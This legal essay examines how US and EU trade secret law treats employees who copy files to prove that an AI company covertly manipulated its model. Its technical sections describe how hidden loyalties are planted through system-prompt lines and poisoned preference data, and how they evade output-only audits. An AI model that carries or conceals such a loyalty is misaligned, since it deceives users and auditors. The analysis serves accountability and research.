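# Trade secret law and the evidence AI whistleblowers need to prove covert model manipulation

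## Trade secrets, whistleblowing and covertly manipulated models

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Examples include recipes, customer lists, source code and manufacturing methods. The holder can sue people who wrongfully obtain, reveal or use the information, and in the United States some of that conduct is also a crime. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models rely heavily on trade secret law because much of what distinguishes their models is in files that nobody outside the company has seen.

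*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) adopts a definition of whistleblowing in which a current or former member of an organisation discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to people who may be able to act on them. The paper's examples include Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. Wylie risked liability under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a person to reveal specified information, whether or not it is a trade secret.

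Trade secret law and whistleblower law conflict when the proof of wrongdoing is a confidential file. This is usually the case with covert manipulation, which is a deliberate, concealed change to a model's behaviour that serves interests not disclosed to its users.

### What counts as a trade secret

In both American and European law, information is a trade secret only if it is secret, its value comes from the secrecy, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. The American definition, in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, covers business, scientific and technical information of every kind, however stored. The European definition is in Article 2 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), and Dubey (2026), in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, traces its three tests to the TRIPS Agreement, a world trade treaty on intellectual property.

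Information shared within a limited circle still counts as secret if others in the trade do not generally know it and cannot easily obtain it. A combination can qualify even if every part is public, as Dubey points out, so a training dataset built from public web pages may be a trade secret if nobody else knows which pages were selected. Reasonable steps to protect secrecy usually include contracts, passwords and access limits.

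A model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, easily meet the value test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training a commercial model in the tens of millions of dollars, and *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights as holding that whole investment in compact, executable form.

Evidence of wrongdoing less clearly meets the value test. The U.S. Code requires the information to be valuable because it is not known to other people who could profit from disclosing or using it. A rival could profit from a clever training method, but it is harder to see how it would profit from one sentence telling a model to flatter another company's chief executive. The European Union directive gives the company a stronger argument. Its recital 14, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, treats information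 as commercially valuable where unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's financial interests or strategic position, and a scandal would harm both. But the same recital presupposes a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and an employee's lawyer would argue that a company has no legitimate interest in concealing a manipulation.

An employee deciding what to copy cannot count on winning that argument. The incriminating sentence will often be in a longer file whose other contents do qualify as trade secrets. No public authority examines trade secrets in advance, so there is no register to consult. Katyal notes that companies often simply assert secrecy over software that may not meet the tests, and that outsiders cannot check the assertion without first seeing the material.

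### Acquiring, disclosing and using

Trade secret law prohibits misappropriation, which means acquiring a trade secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent. An employee can be liable for one of these acts without having committed the others.

Whether acquiring a trade secret is wrongful depends on whether the means were improper. Under the U.S. Code, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. An engineer who opens a confidential file because the job requires it has not used improper means. Copying the file to a personal drive is more contestable, because the company will call it a breach of the duty of secrecy and the engineer can reply that the information is still secret if nobody else has seen the copy. European law is more explicit. Article 4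 of the European Union directive lists unauthorised copying of electronic files as unlawful acquisition, including files from which someone could deduce the secret.

Copying can also be a federal crime. The offence of trade secret theft covers downloading, photographing and duplicating, and carries up to ten years in prison. It applies only to someone who intends the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and who intends or knows that this will injure the owner, a description that fits most whistleblowers poorly.

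Disclosure means passing the information to somebody else, such as a regulator, a lawyer, a journalist or a competitor. It can be unlawful even when the person learned the secret honestly, because it can breach an NDA or another duty of confidence. Recipients are also at risk. For example, a newspaper may commit misappropriation by publishing a secret if it knows, or ought to know, that its source broke such a duty.

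Building a rival product is the obvious way to "use" a trade secret, but the term may be broader. Unlike a written instruction, which is evidence as soon as somebody reads it, a saved copy of a model shows very little until somebody runs it, and a company could argue that running it counts as use.

U.S. and European Union law both protect some whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets, but neither gives them general permission to take their employer's files. The U.S. Code bars trade secret liability for certain confidential disclosures to officials or lawyers and for sealed court filings, and the EU directive has an exception for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

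### How someone can manipulate a model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, gets its abilities from training. The developer's computers first adjust the model's weights using large amounts of data, then adjust them again in post-training. This second stage shapes the model's behavior, including its tone, what it refuses, and which of several acceptable answers it gives. A person with the right access can interfere during training or change the model's instructions without altering the weights.

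Changing a model's system prompt is the quicker way to manipulate it. A system prompt is text that an operator places before a user's messages to instruct the model, often without showing it to the user. One added line can alter the answers in every later conversation, and whoever added it can quickly delete it.

Post-training changes the model's weights. It often uses preference examples, each consisting of a question, two candidate answers and a label marking the better one. Training adjusts the weights to make answers resembling the preferred ones more probable. If the label goes to whichever answer is kinder to a certain firm, over enough questions, the finished model will tend to favor that firm even with no instruction in its prompt. The process leaves behind training records (the examples, preference labels, reward rules and run logs) and any checkpoints, which are copies of the weights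 the developer saved at particular moments.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, explain why covert manipulation is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Security tools can flag an altered line of ordinary software, but poisoned training examples become part of what the model has learned and leave no obvious trace in the finished system. They cite work in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion weights. They list insiders among the likely attackers, along with nation states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents.

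Some covert manipulations are easier to detect than others. Banerjee and Aarne regard a general political slant as the least worrying kind, since standard evaluations catch it fairly easily. Behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase is harder to find. A hidden loyalty, which makes a model favour a particular person or organisation, may be harder still if the model advances their interests across many situations without a fixed trigger.

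The technical literature mostly calls covert model manipulation of this kind a "secret loyalty". The definition in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* requires that someone intentionally caused the model to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. That actor, the "principal", could be a government, a corporation or an executive at the model's developer. Open favouritism is a different problem. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives the example of a directive that a developer documents in its model specification, which customers and the press can at least read and object to.

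Much of the present concern goes back to *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI systems could take over the work of those who might refuse. Systems secretly loyal to the head of a company or a state would then give that person a hidden route to power. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, credit the report with identifying such loyalties as a distinct threat. A coup is the extreme case, but a model that quietly favoured one supplier or one politician would already matter, because 64 per cent of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, according to a survey cited by Banerjee and Aarne.

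### Why an insider needs files

People outside an AI company see only what its model writes. If a journalist notices that a chatbot keeps steering users who ask about an industry towards one firm's products, the AI company can reply that models sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody intended this behaviour.

Sometimes that will be true. In July 2025 people discovered that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recounts that xAI acknowledged the behaviour as unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. Nobody can confirm or refute that explanation from the answers alone. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes two histories that could produce similar models: an employee tampers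 with post-training data to plant a loyalty, or a badly designed reward accidentally makes the model loyal to the chief executive. A user might be unable to tell the resulting models apart. The difference lies in what people at the company did and intended, and the records of that belong to the company.

Testing a model from outside does not reliably reveal covert manipulation. When Lamerton and Roger planted a narrow loyalty in open models, audits limited to outputs mostly missed it, while a check of the training data picked out planted examples.

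Courts can order a company to hand over documents, but Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found that litigation often fails at the first step. Many explanations can fit the same outputs and only some of them create liability, so a claimant needs internal evidence. The claimant must first justify the request for that evidence, which is difficult without having seen any. Companies also invoke trade secrecy to oppose the request. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings where parties contested access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence.

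The history of FST, another DNA program built on the same method, shows what such files can contain. An audit of its source code found that the program was designed to leave out weakly informative parts of the DNA, a choice that turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have learned of this choice from the program's documentation. The auditors had the code only because a court had ordered its release in earlier litigation.

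Delay makes manipulation harder to prove. Cen and colleagues note that a developer may update or retire a model before anyone can examine the version responsible, and a line in a system prompt can vanish even faster. But they also note that one kind of access can often substitute for another. Someone without a model's weights may still learn a lot about it with usage logs, computing power and freedom to query it. An insider may therefore sometimes be able to prove the same thing with a small file as with a very large one.

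Secrecy rules can help conceal a manipulation. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee counts a loyalty as secret if institutional access policies keep reasonable evaluators from the information they would need to uncover it. On that view, a company can conceal a manipulation without any technical skill if it keeps everyone who might recognise it away from the records.

### An invented case

An engineer works on post-training at a large AI company and signed an NDA on joining. While tracing a fault, the engineer finds a line in the system prompt of the company's main chatbot that instructs the model to present the chief executive's business and political interests favourably and never to mention the instruction. The engineer then finds 2,000 preference examples in which the preferred answer always favours the chief executive, internal messages ordering a colleague to add them, and two checkpoints,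 one from before the model was trained on the examples and one from after. The engineer can open all of this with an ordinary login, but nobody has given permission to copy it elsewhere.

| Item | Rough size | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt with the concealed line | A few kilobytes | The instruction, in words |
| 2,000 preference examples | A few megabytes | Which answers the training rewarded |
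| Internal messages | A few kilobytes | Who ordered the examples |
| Two checkpoints | About one terabyte each | The model before and after |

A checkpoint of this model stores 500 billion weights at two bytes each, or one terabyte in total. The preference examples, at roughly two kilobytes each, total about four megabytes, so a single checkpoint is about 250,000 times larger. The engineer could print the messages or attach the examples to an email. Moving a checkpoint would take a dedicated drive or a long upload of the sort that security staff watch for, and whoever received it would have the core of the company's product along with the evidence.

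The engineer could take the matter to a lawyer, a regulator, an outside researcher or a newspaper, in San Francisco or in Dublin, and the law treats these choices differently. Which of the four items may the engineer copy, and who may the engineer give them to?

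## The US immunity for confidential disclosure to officials and lawyers

In the United States, someone who suspects lawbreaking can give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, in confidence, without becoming liable under trade secret law. Congress created this immunity, section 1833(b) of Title 18, in 2016 as part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which also gave companies a federal right to sue over trade secrets. The section is fairly clear about who may receive evidence but much less clear about whether an employee may copy it.

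### Why Congress created it

Federal law already had a narrower exception. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which made trade secret theft a federal crime, did not prohibit reporting a suspected violation to a government body with lawful authority over that violation, so an employee who reported to the wrong agency was not protected. The exception also had no effect on civil suits under state law, which then governed most trade secret disputes, and it did not cover showing documents to a lawyer. The notes to the U.S. Code preserve the old wording.

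Judges had partly filled the gap with a privilege for disclosures that served an important public interest. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* that this privilege was too uncertain to be of much use, and summarised the argument for the CLS Blue Sky Blog in *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (2016). The privilege depended on the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the employee had obtained the secret. Employees could not predict how a court would weigh these factors, and most had never heard of the privilege. Meanwhile, a growing number of companies were suing whistleblowers and their lawyers for breaking NDAs.

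Menell's solution was to let whistleblowers give secrets to people who already have a duty to keep them. Government officials face penalties for leaking trade secrets, and lawyers must protect what clients tell them. If the information goes no further, the company keeps its secret and loses only the ability to use secrecy to hide a possible crime.

Senators Charles Grassley and Patrick Leahy turned the idea into an amendment, which passed by voice vote without objection, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016). In the floor debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2015* (2016), Grassley argued that whistleblowers reveal fraud and abuse that would otherwise stay hidden. Leahy said in his statement, printed in the Congressional Record as *Defend Trade Secrets Bill* (2016), that employers should not be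 able to "bully whistleblowers" by threatening a trade secret suit. He also credited Menell's scholarship. The Senate passed the bill by 87 votes to 0. An opponent of the wider Act, writing in Freedom to Tinker's *The Defend Trade Secrets Act and Whistleblowers* (2016), still welcomed the provision as narrow but potentially useful.

### What a protected disclosure requires

The immunity covers "an individual", including a former employee or a contractor, but probably not a newspaper company or a research organisation. It removes both criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law, although the Act does not otherwise displace state trade secret law. The immunity's text refers only to trade secret law, so claims for breach of contract are a separate matter.

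The immunity covers disclosing a trade secret, which is information rather than a document. An engineer who remembers a line in a system prompt can disclose it by reciting it to a lawyer, without copying anything, although a company can deny a recollection more easily than a file.

The disclosure must be "in confidence", so a statement at a public hearing or a social media post addressed to a senator would not qualify. Katyal points out that agencies have long experience of keeping trade secrets confidential. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews secret manufacturing methods, and freedom of information law exempts trade secrets from release. If officials did reveal a secret, its owner could seek compensation from the government under the Constitution.

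The recipient must be a federal, state or local government official, or an attorney. The official no longer needs authority over the suspected violation, so an employee can go to a member of Congress or a state prosecutor without working out which agency enforces which law. The attorney does not have to be the employee's own, because the immunity provision refers to "an attorney", whereas the provision on retaliation suits refers to the attorney "of the individual". A lawyer at a campaigning organisation therefore seems to qualify if they receive the information in confidence and for the right purpose.

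The immunity covers disclosure to an official "directly or indirectly", so a lawyer may pass the material on. It is less clear whether the lawyer may first show it to a technical expert. Katyal notes in a footnote that hiring experts to audit a trade secret may raise issues the statute does not yet address, and suggests there are arguments for extending the immunity to those experts. This matters more for AI than for most evidence, because a lawyer who can read an email unaided would need an expert to learn anything from a file of model weights. Experts working for a government agency have clearer protection, because a separate part of section 1833 exempts otherwise lawful activity by government bodies from the federal trade secret statute.

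The person must make the disclosure "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating" a suspected violation. If an employee sends a file to a lawyer partly to report a violation and partly to bargain for better severance, the company can argue that the immunity doesn't apply. Disliking the chief executive should matter less, because the requirement concerns the purpose of the disclosure, and someone acting out of spite can still disclose solely to report a crime. Menell argues in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that once an employee swears to a proper purpose, the company should have to produce concrete evidence of another one. Otherwise a company could force any whistleblower through an expensive lawsuit just by disputing their motives, which Congress sought to prevent by choosing an immunity over an ordinary defence. The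 first court to apply the provision took a different view.

The requirement of a "suspected violation of law" may exclude some hidden loyalties. The employee's suspicion does not have to be correct, and "law" is a broad term. Katyal argues that it includes the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers*, by the law firm Foley, describes a court that readily accepted one employee's discrimination claims. But a company that secretly trains a model to favour its chief executive may not break any specific law. An engineer who thinks this is wrong, but has no idea what law it might violate, has a weak claim to the immunity. Deception is probably the most promising theory, especially if the company advertises the model as impartial. Asking a lawyer whether the conduct is illegal arguably counts as "investigating",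 though the company could reply that the engineer did not yet suspect anything unlawful.

### Court filings and retaliation suits

The immunity also covers a trade secret in a complaint or other court document, as long as the person files it under seal, meaning the court keeps it from the public. Unlike the rule for disclosures to officials and lawyers, this one does not require that the filing serve solely to report a violation.

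Sealed filing fits well with the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal and gives the evidence to the government, which investigates before the defendant learns of the case. A lawyer might consider such a suit if an AI company sold a federal agency a chatbot that it described as neutral but had secretly instructed to be biased. The lawyer would need to show fraud and not just bias.

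An employee who sues their employer over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may also disclose the trade secret to their attorney and use it in the proceeding. They must file any document containing the secret under seal and must not otherwise disclose it without a court order. The immunity covers "use" of a secret only in such a suit. Because the retaliation must be for reporting, an employee whom the company dismisses for copying files, before any report, may struggle to rely on this provision.

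### The notice employers must give

An employer must describe the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. The contract can instead refer to a company policy on reporting suspected violations. For this purpose, "employee" includes contractors and consultants. The rule applies to contracts signed or updated after 11 May 2016.

An employer that leaves out the notice cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney fees from that employee under the Act. Exemplary damages are an extra award of up to twice the ordinary damages, available when someone misappropriates a secret wilfully and maliciously. If a company proved losses of $5 million, for example, leaving out the notice could cost it up to $10 million in exemplary damages, plus its attorney fees.

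This penalty is fairly weak. The company can still sue, obtain an injunction and recover the $5 million. The provision sets no fine and does not mention extra damages under state law. Employees have the immunity with or without the notice, so the notice is mainly useful for telling them about a right they might otherwise never discover. An engineer whose NDA lacks the notice has a smaller potential liability, but no additional permission to take anything.

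### What the immunity leaves out

The main immunity covers disclosing a secret, but not acquiring or using it. The Senate Judiciary Committee said it was immunising "the act of disclosure", not otherwise unlawful acts such as gaining access to material by unauthorised means. An employee might therefore be immune for handing a file to a lawyer but still face a claim for copying it.

One argument against such a strict reading is that Menell describes the immunity as allowing employees to share company *documents* with their lawyers, which they can do only if they have the documents. If every copy exposed the employee to a suit, the immunity would mainly protect people who disclosed information from memory. On the other hand, the same Act lists acquisition as a form of misappropriation alongside disclosure and use, so Congress could have included it in the immunity but did not.

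The risk may depend on the kind of file. Under the Act's definition, acquiring a secret is misappropriation only if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it was acquired by improper means. An engineer who has read a system prompt in the course of work already knows the secret, and can argue that copying the prompt did not "acquire" it again. That argument is much weaker for a checkpoint, because nobody can learn 500 billion numbers by opening a file. The engineer personally comes to possess that secret only by copying the checkpoint.

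Running the checkpoint would raise a separate problem because it uses the trade secret rather than disclosing it. An engineer who copied a model to a home computer and prompted it there to confirm a suspicion would be investigating, but the immunity protects disclosures made for the purpose of investigating, not the investigation itself.

The list of recipients also omits journalists, the general public, colleagues and outside evaluators (independent researchers who test models). An engineer who discusses a file with a colleague who already has access to it reveals nothing new and takes little risk. Sending the file to someone on another team without access is riskier, even if the engineer only wants a second opinion.

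The committee wrote in a footnote to its report that courts should apply the Act consistently with *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, a 2001 Supreme Court decision that protected members of the press who disclosed information another person had obtained illegally, particularly on a matter of public concern. A newspaper that publishes the concealed line from a system prompt could rely on that case. The engineer who supplied the line would have much more difficulty, because the decision concerned people who had played no part in the illegal acquisition, and section 1833(b) does not protect a source for disclosures to a newspaper.

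The 2016 amendment reduced protection in one respect. The new exception requires that a report to the proper agency be confidential and have a single purpose, while the old one required neither.

### When copying is a crime

Under section 1832, the general offence of trade secret theft, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and intended or knew that the offence would injure an owner. The section also covers knowingly receiving a stolen secret, as well as attempts and conspiracies.

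A prosecutor might be able to prove the injury element against a whistleblower, who usually knows that the company will lose customers or money if it is exposed. The defence could answer that the company's own misconduct caused the damage. The economic benefit element is much harder to prove, because someone who copies training examples only to show them to a regulator does not intend anybody to profit from the company's methods.

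Senators debating the Act cited very different cases. According to the Congressional Record (2016), a former employee of the agricultural company Cargill gave trade secrets to a Chinese university and received an 87-month sentence. An employee of the paint company Valspar tried to take formulas worth $20 million to a Chinese firm in exchange for a senior job.

Whistleblower awards make the question harder. Under the False Claims Act, a successful whistleblower receives a share of what the government recovers, and the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform statute, established rewards for confidential reports to securities and commodities regulators. A prosecutor could argue that an employee who hopes for such a reward intends to turn the secret to their own economic benefit, since "anyone other than the owner" is wide enough to include the employee.

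An award probably does not change the answer. The government pays it out of money it recovers, in return for help in establishing a violation and not for the secret's commercial value. Menell treats the reward programmes as part of the law enforcement system that the immunity supports. It would be odd if Congress offered people money to report and then treated their interest in the money as proof of theft. The same reasoning helps to answer a company's claim that a reward-seeker was not acting "solely" to report. But the immunity does not expressly cover the copying that comes before a report, so some uncertainty remains. Gain from any other source would be far more dangerous, whether a fee from a newspaper, a job at a rival or a profit from betting against the company's shares.

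Section 1831, on economic espionage, applies to someone who intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government, or an instrumentality or agent of one. The benefit does not have to be economic, and the prosecutor does not have to prove any intended injury to the owner. The maximum penalty for an individual is 15 years in prison and a fine of $5 million. An employee who reports only to American officials has no reason to worry about this offence. Sending files to a regulator in Dublin is less clear-cut, because the regulator belongs to a foreign government and the evidence arguably benefits it. The immunity in section 1833(b) does not cover disclosure to foreign officials, although a prosecution for espionage on these facts seems very unlikely.

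Prosecutions under either section are uncommon. Senator Orrin Hatch told the Senate in 2016 that federal prosecutors had charged only about 300 defendants in 20 years. JD Supra (2024) reports that prosecutors charged 47 people with trade secret theft between 2019 and 2022. Hatch had also heard from an experienced practitioner that the Justice Department typically considered only cases with more than $100,000 in damages. One sentence from a system prompt would be hard to value at that much, but a checkpoint of a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train would not.

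### Could the immunity open up AI systems?

Katyal thinks the immunity could make opaque AI systems accountable, a use that most of its sponsors never mentioned. Katyal's main concern is discrimination by automated systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job or parole. The people affected usually cannot examine the software, because its owner claims trade secrecy, and they may not even know that they have a complaint. Employees do have the necessary knowledge, and Katyal argues that they should feel able to take source code to a lawyer or a federal official, who can study it without destroying its secrecy.

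Some evidence from other industries suggests that this could work. According to figures Katyal cites, nearly 40 per cent of corporate fraud cases were first detected through employee tips, compared with 16.5 per cent through internal audits. At Volkswagen, secrecy helped to conceal from regulators for years that diesel software made cars perform differently during emissions tests. Katyal also expects some deterrence, since managers may behave better if they know that any engineer could report them.

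Katyal concedes that source code reveals little by itself. A learning system's behaviour depends on its data, so investigators often have to run the system to find out what it does. This limitation is serious in discrimination cases, where there may be no incriminating sentence to find, and it applies fully to model weights. It matters much less for a system prompt that instructs a model to flatter someone, because a lawyer can understand the instruction by reading it.

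A more practical worry is that companies will respond by showing sensitive material to fewer people. Katyal quotes a lawyer who observed that people cannot disclose information they have no access to. If only the chief executive's most trusted staff could open the system prompt, the engineer in the invented case would never have found the line. Katyal also regrets that the immunity does not cover disclosures to academics and watchdog groups. This omission is probably more harmful for AI than for accounting fraud, because those groups include many of the people who know how to test a model.

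### The immunity in the invented case

Suppose the engineer works in San Francisco and suspects the company is deceiving its customers. The table shows whether section 1833(b) would cover giving the evidence to each possible recipient. It does not address copying the evidence.

| Recipient | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer in San Francisco | Yes | Any attorney qualifies if the disclosure is confidential and solely for reporting or investigating |
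| A US regulator or member of Congress | Yes, on the same conditions | The official needs no authority over the violation |
| A US court | Yes | The engineer must file under seal |
| A regulator in Dublin | No | The text lists only federal, state and local officials |
| A lawyer in Dublin | Unclear | Section 1833(b) does not define "attorney" |
| An outside researcher | Generally no | A lawyer might argue that the researcher is an indirect route to an official |
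| A newspaper | No | The text does not include the press |

The engineer's safest first step is to talk to a lawyer. The engineer can recite the concealed line, describe the 2,000 preference examples, name whoever ordered them, and explain where the company stores the two checkpoints. These are all disclosures that don't require copying anything, and they may give an official enough detail to demand the originals. The lawyer can also consider whether the company's advertising makes deception a plausible violation.

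Copying the system prompt or the messages first would produce better evidence, and the engineer could argue that these files contain only what an ordinary login had already revealed. Copying a checkpoint would be much harder to defend. It could also lead the company to seek a seizure order under the Act, which allows a judge in extraordinary circumstances to have property seized without warning the person who holds it. The Senate Judiciary Committee expected judges to use this power when, for instance, a defendant was about to disclose a secret to a third party. The company would have to show that it was likely to prove misappropriation by improper means. If the judge agreed, the court would keep the drive until a hearing, normally within seven days.

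If the engineer waits, the concealed line may be gone before any official asks to see it, and section 1833(b) does not expressly allow the engineer to save a copy in the meantime.

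## How courts have ruled when employees took files and claimed the immunity

Between 2016 and 2021, federal trial judges ruled in at least seven disputes in which employees had copied their employer's files and later claimed the immunity. None of the disputes was about AI. Most of the employees failed to get the trade secret claims dismissed early. The employee in the latest of the seven cases succeeded, and the judge also held that the companies could not avoid the immunity by suing over how he had obtained the files.

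A defendant who thinks a lawsuit has no legal basis can ask the judge to dismiss it at the outset. The judge then assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and looks at little else. If the judge refuses, the case moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery is slow and expensive, so a right that takes effect only afterward may be of little use to an employee without much money.

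### The boxes from Unum's office

Timothy Loftus had worked for the insurer Unum since 1985 and was a director in its disability insurance business. In September 2016, Unum's lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation into its claims handling. According to Judge Hillman's federal court opinion in *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), cameras recorded Loftus leaving the office the following Sunday with two boxes and a briefcase, and on Tuesday evening with a shopping bag full of documents. On Thursday he refused to answer an investigator's questions, then left with his company laptop and another bag. Unum got the laptop back on 24 October, but Loftus's lawyer kept the papers and made copies. Unum sued on 25 October, according to the court docket on PacerMonitor.

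Loftus did not deny that the papers contained trade secrets. He asked for dismissal because he had given them to his lawyer to act against unlawful conduct by Unum. Hillman refused because nobody had yet established what the documents were, whether Loftus had given his lawyer all of them, or whether he planned to use them for anything besides investigating a violation. Loftus had also not filed any lawsuit that the documents could support.

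His lawyer's letters were ambiguous too. The passages Menell quotes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog described the papers as possible evidence in government inquiries that Loftus had secured to prevent their destruction, but also mentioned advice on his "legal position vis a vis his employer". Someone worried only about losing their job might seek the same advice. An engineer's lawyer could avoid this ambiguity by naming the suspected violation in the first letter to the company.

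Hillman also granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. Loftus and his lawyer had one day to deliver all the documents to the court. They also had to destroy their copies, stop giving documents to anyone else without the court's permission, and state under oath whether they had already shared any. Hillman based the order on conversion, which means wrongfully taking control of someone else's property, and did not decide whether Unum was likely to win its trade secret claim. The immunity bars liability only under trade secret law, so Loftus might have lost the papers even if his immunity argument had succeeded. In that case, Unum would probably have had to seek them in state court.

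Hillman thought the order caused Loftus little hardship, because he could request the documents in discovery if he ever sued. That reasoning works only if the documents still exist by then and the employee can describe them. The order addressed the first problem by sending the originals to the court instead of straight back to Unum, and by requiring the parties to prepare an index. An engineer who had saved a concealed system prompt would want at least the same arrangement, because the company could otherwise delete the prompt once it had the engineer's copy.

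The parties ended the case by agreement in February 2017, four months after it began. No court ruled on whether the immunity protected Loftus.

### An immunity from suit or a defence to prove?

Menell, whose proposal had led to the immunity, thought Hillman had misunderstood it. An immunity from suit is meant to spare defendants the lawsuit itself, not just help them win it as an ordinary defence does. Menell pointed out that Congress titled the provision "Immunity" and told employers to notify their staff of "the immunity". He compared it with the qualified immunity that protects police officers and other officials from some claims for damages. In *Saucier v. Katz* (2001), the Supreme Court described qualified immunity as more than a "mere defense" and told judges to decide as early as possible whether it applies.

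The CLS Blue Sky Blog article also objects that Hillman relied on Loftus not having sued. Whistleblower cases often begin this way, including the sealed suits that the False Claims Act allows. The court made Loftus swear whether he had given documents to anyone else, which risked revealing a government investigation to Unum before the government was ready.

Other judges have not accepted Menell's view. In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio*, Calabrese (2021) ruled for the employee but still wrote that immunity is "without question" an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to raise and establish. A court can dismiss a case early on such a defence only if the company's complaint, including anything it attaches or incorporates, shows that the defence applies. The wording of section 1833(b) gives Calabrese's view some support, because "shall not be held" liable describes how a lawsuit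 must end and does not clearly forbid anyone to start one.

Whether the protection is called an immunity or a defence probably matters less than who has to prove the employee's purpose. Officials must raise qualified immunity as a defence too, but judges still try to decide it early. A judge could treat the whistleblower immunity similarly by adopting Menell's rule that the company must produce evidence against the employee's sworn account. Hillman instead treated the gaps in the evidence as a reason to let Unum's case continue.

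The label could also affect appeals. Officials who lose an early ruling on qualified immunity can often appeal before trial. If whistleblowers had the same right, someone in Loftus's position could have appealed before giving up or settling.

### What decides an early dismissal

Early dismissal has depended on whether the pleadings show what the employee took, who received it and why. This gives the company a considerable advantage, because it usually writes the complaint. Taylor and Stein (2019), writing for companies that own trade secrets in *How Safe Is That Harbor?*, saw the early rulings as a reason to sue quickly. Unum went to court before Loftus did, and its complaint left out most of what a judge would have needed to find him immune.

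| Ruling | What the employee took | Obstacle to the immunity | Trade secret claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unum v. Loftus* (2016) | Boxes and bags of papers, a laptop | Unclear contents, recipients and purpose | Continued |
| *Christian v. Lannett* (2018) | About 22,000 pages | None | Dismissed |
| *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018) | Dozens of documents, phone photographs | Unclear what she reported and whether in confidence | Continued |
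| *Argos v. Young* (2019) | Documents, photographs, recordings | Much of it allegedly unrelated to the violation | Continued |
| *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2020) | Documents emailed to a personal account | Unclear which documents, why, and whether a lawyer received them | Continued |
| *Sorensen v. Polukoff* (2020) | Material on possible health care fraud | Alleged use of the material to compete | Continued in part |
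| *FirstEnergy v. Pircio* (2021) | 57 files | None | Dismissed |

Bodor had accused 1-800 Remodel of sex discrimination and complained to a state agency, and the company suspected her of overstating her hours. When she found out that it was investigating her, she forwarded confidential documents to her personal email, photographed others and deleted information from her work account. The timing probably did not help her. She argued that she took the documents to report the company to California's licensing board for contractors, but the judge could not tell from the pleadings what her complaints were about or whether she had made them in confidence. An employee can easily avoid the second problem by asking the agency in writing for confidential treatment and keeping the reply.

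Garcia claimed that his employer had violated disability law by firing him, and the employer responded with trade secret claims over documents he had emailed to himself. Calabrese describes this as another case in which the judge needed discovery to learn basic facts. Sending files to a personal account does not show that a lawyer received them.

Argos is more worrying for whistleblowers because Christopher Young, unlike Loftus, had filed a whistleblower suit. According to Berman Fink Van Horn's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update* (2020), Young sued in 2013, accusing his employer Argos, a supplier of ready-mix concrete, of fixing prices. Federal and state authorities investigated but declined to take up the claims, and Young's lawyer moved to withdraw the suit in 2016. Argos dismissed Young at around the same time, and he joined a competitor. Two years later Argos sued both Young and his new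 employer. According to its complaint, Young had secretly printed papers in his office, photographed emails and recorded private conversations.

Young replied that he had copied the documents for his lawyer, and he could point to a lawsuit as proof. The judge still refused to dismiss the claim because Argos alleged that much of the material had nothing to do with price fixing. Berman Fink Van Horn thought the ruling sound on that record but worried that if a company can defeat the immunity at this stage merely by alleging that some documents were irrelevant, almost any company can do it. The firm also suspected that Argos was retaliating, since a company seriously concerned about stolen secrets would not have waited so long.

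The immunity does not expressly require every document to be relevant. Before 2016, some courts required whistleblowers to show they had handed over only relevant information, and Menell lists this among the problems Congress meant to solve. But irrelevant material can still be evidence of why an employee took the files. For example, someone who takes a customer list along with proof of price fixing may want the list for a new job.

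The engineer in the invented case would have a good defence for taking the 2,000 preference examples, because all of them favour the chief executive. Taking a checkpoint is harder to defend on this ground, because it contains everything the model has learned, most of which has nothing to do with the manipulation. The engineer could reply that nobody can separate the manipulated part of a model's weights from the rest, so there was no smaller file to take.

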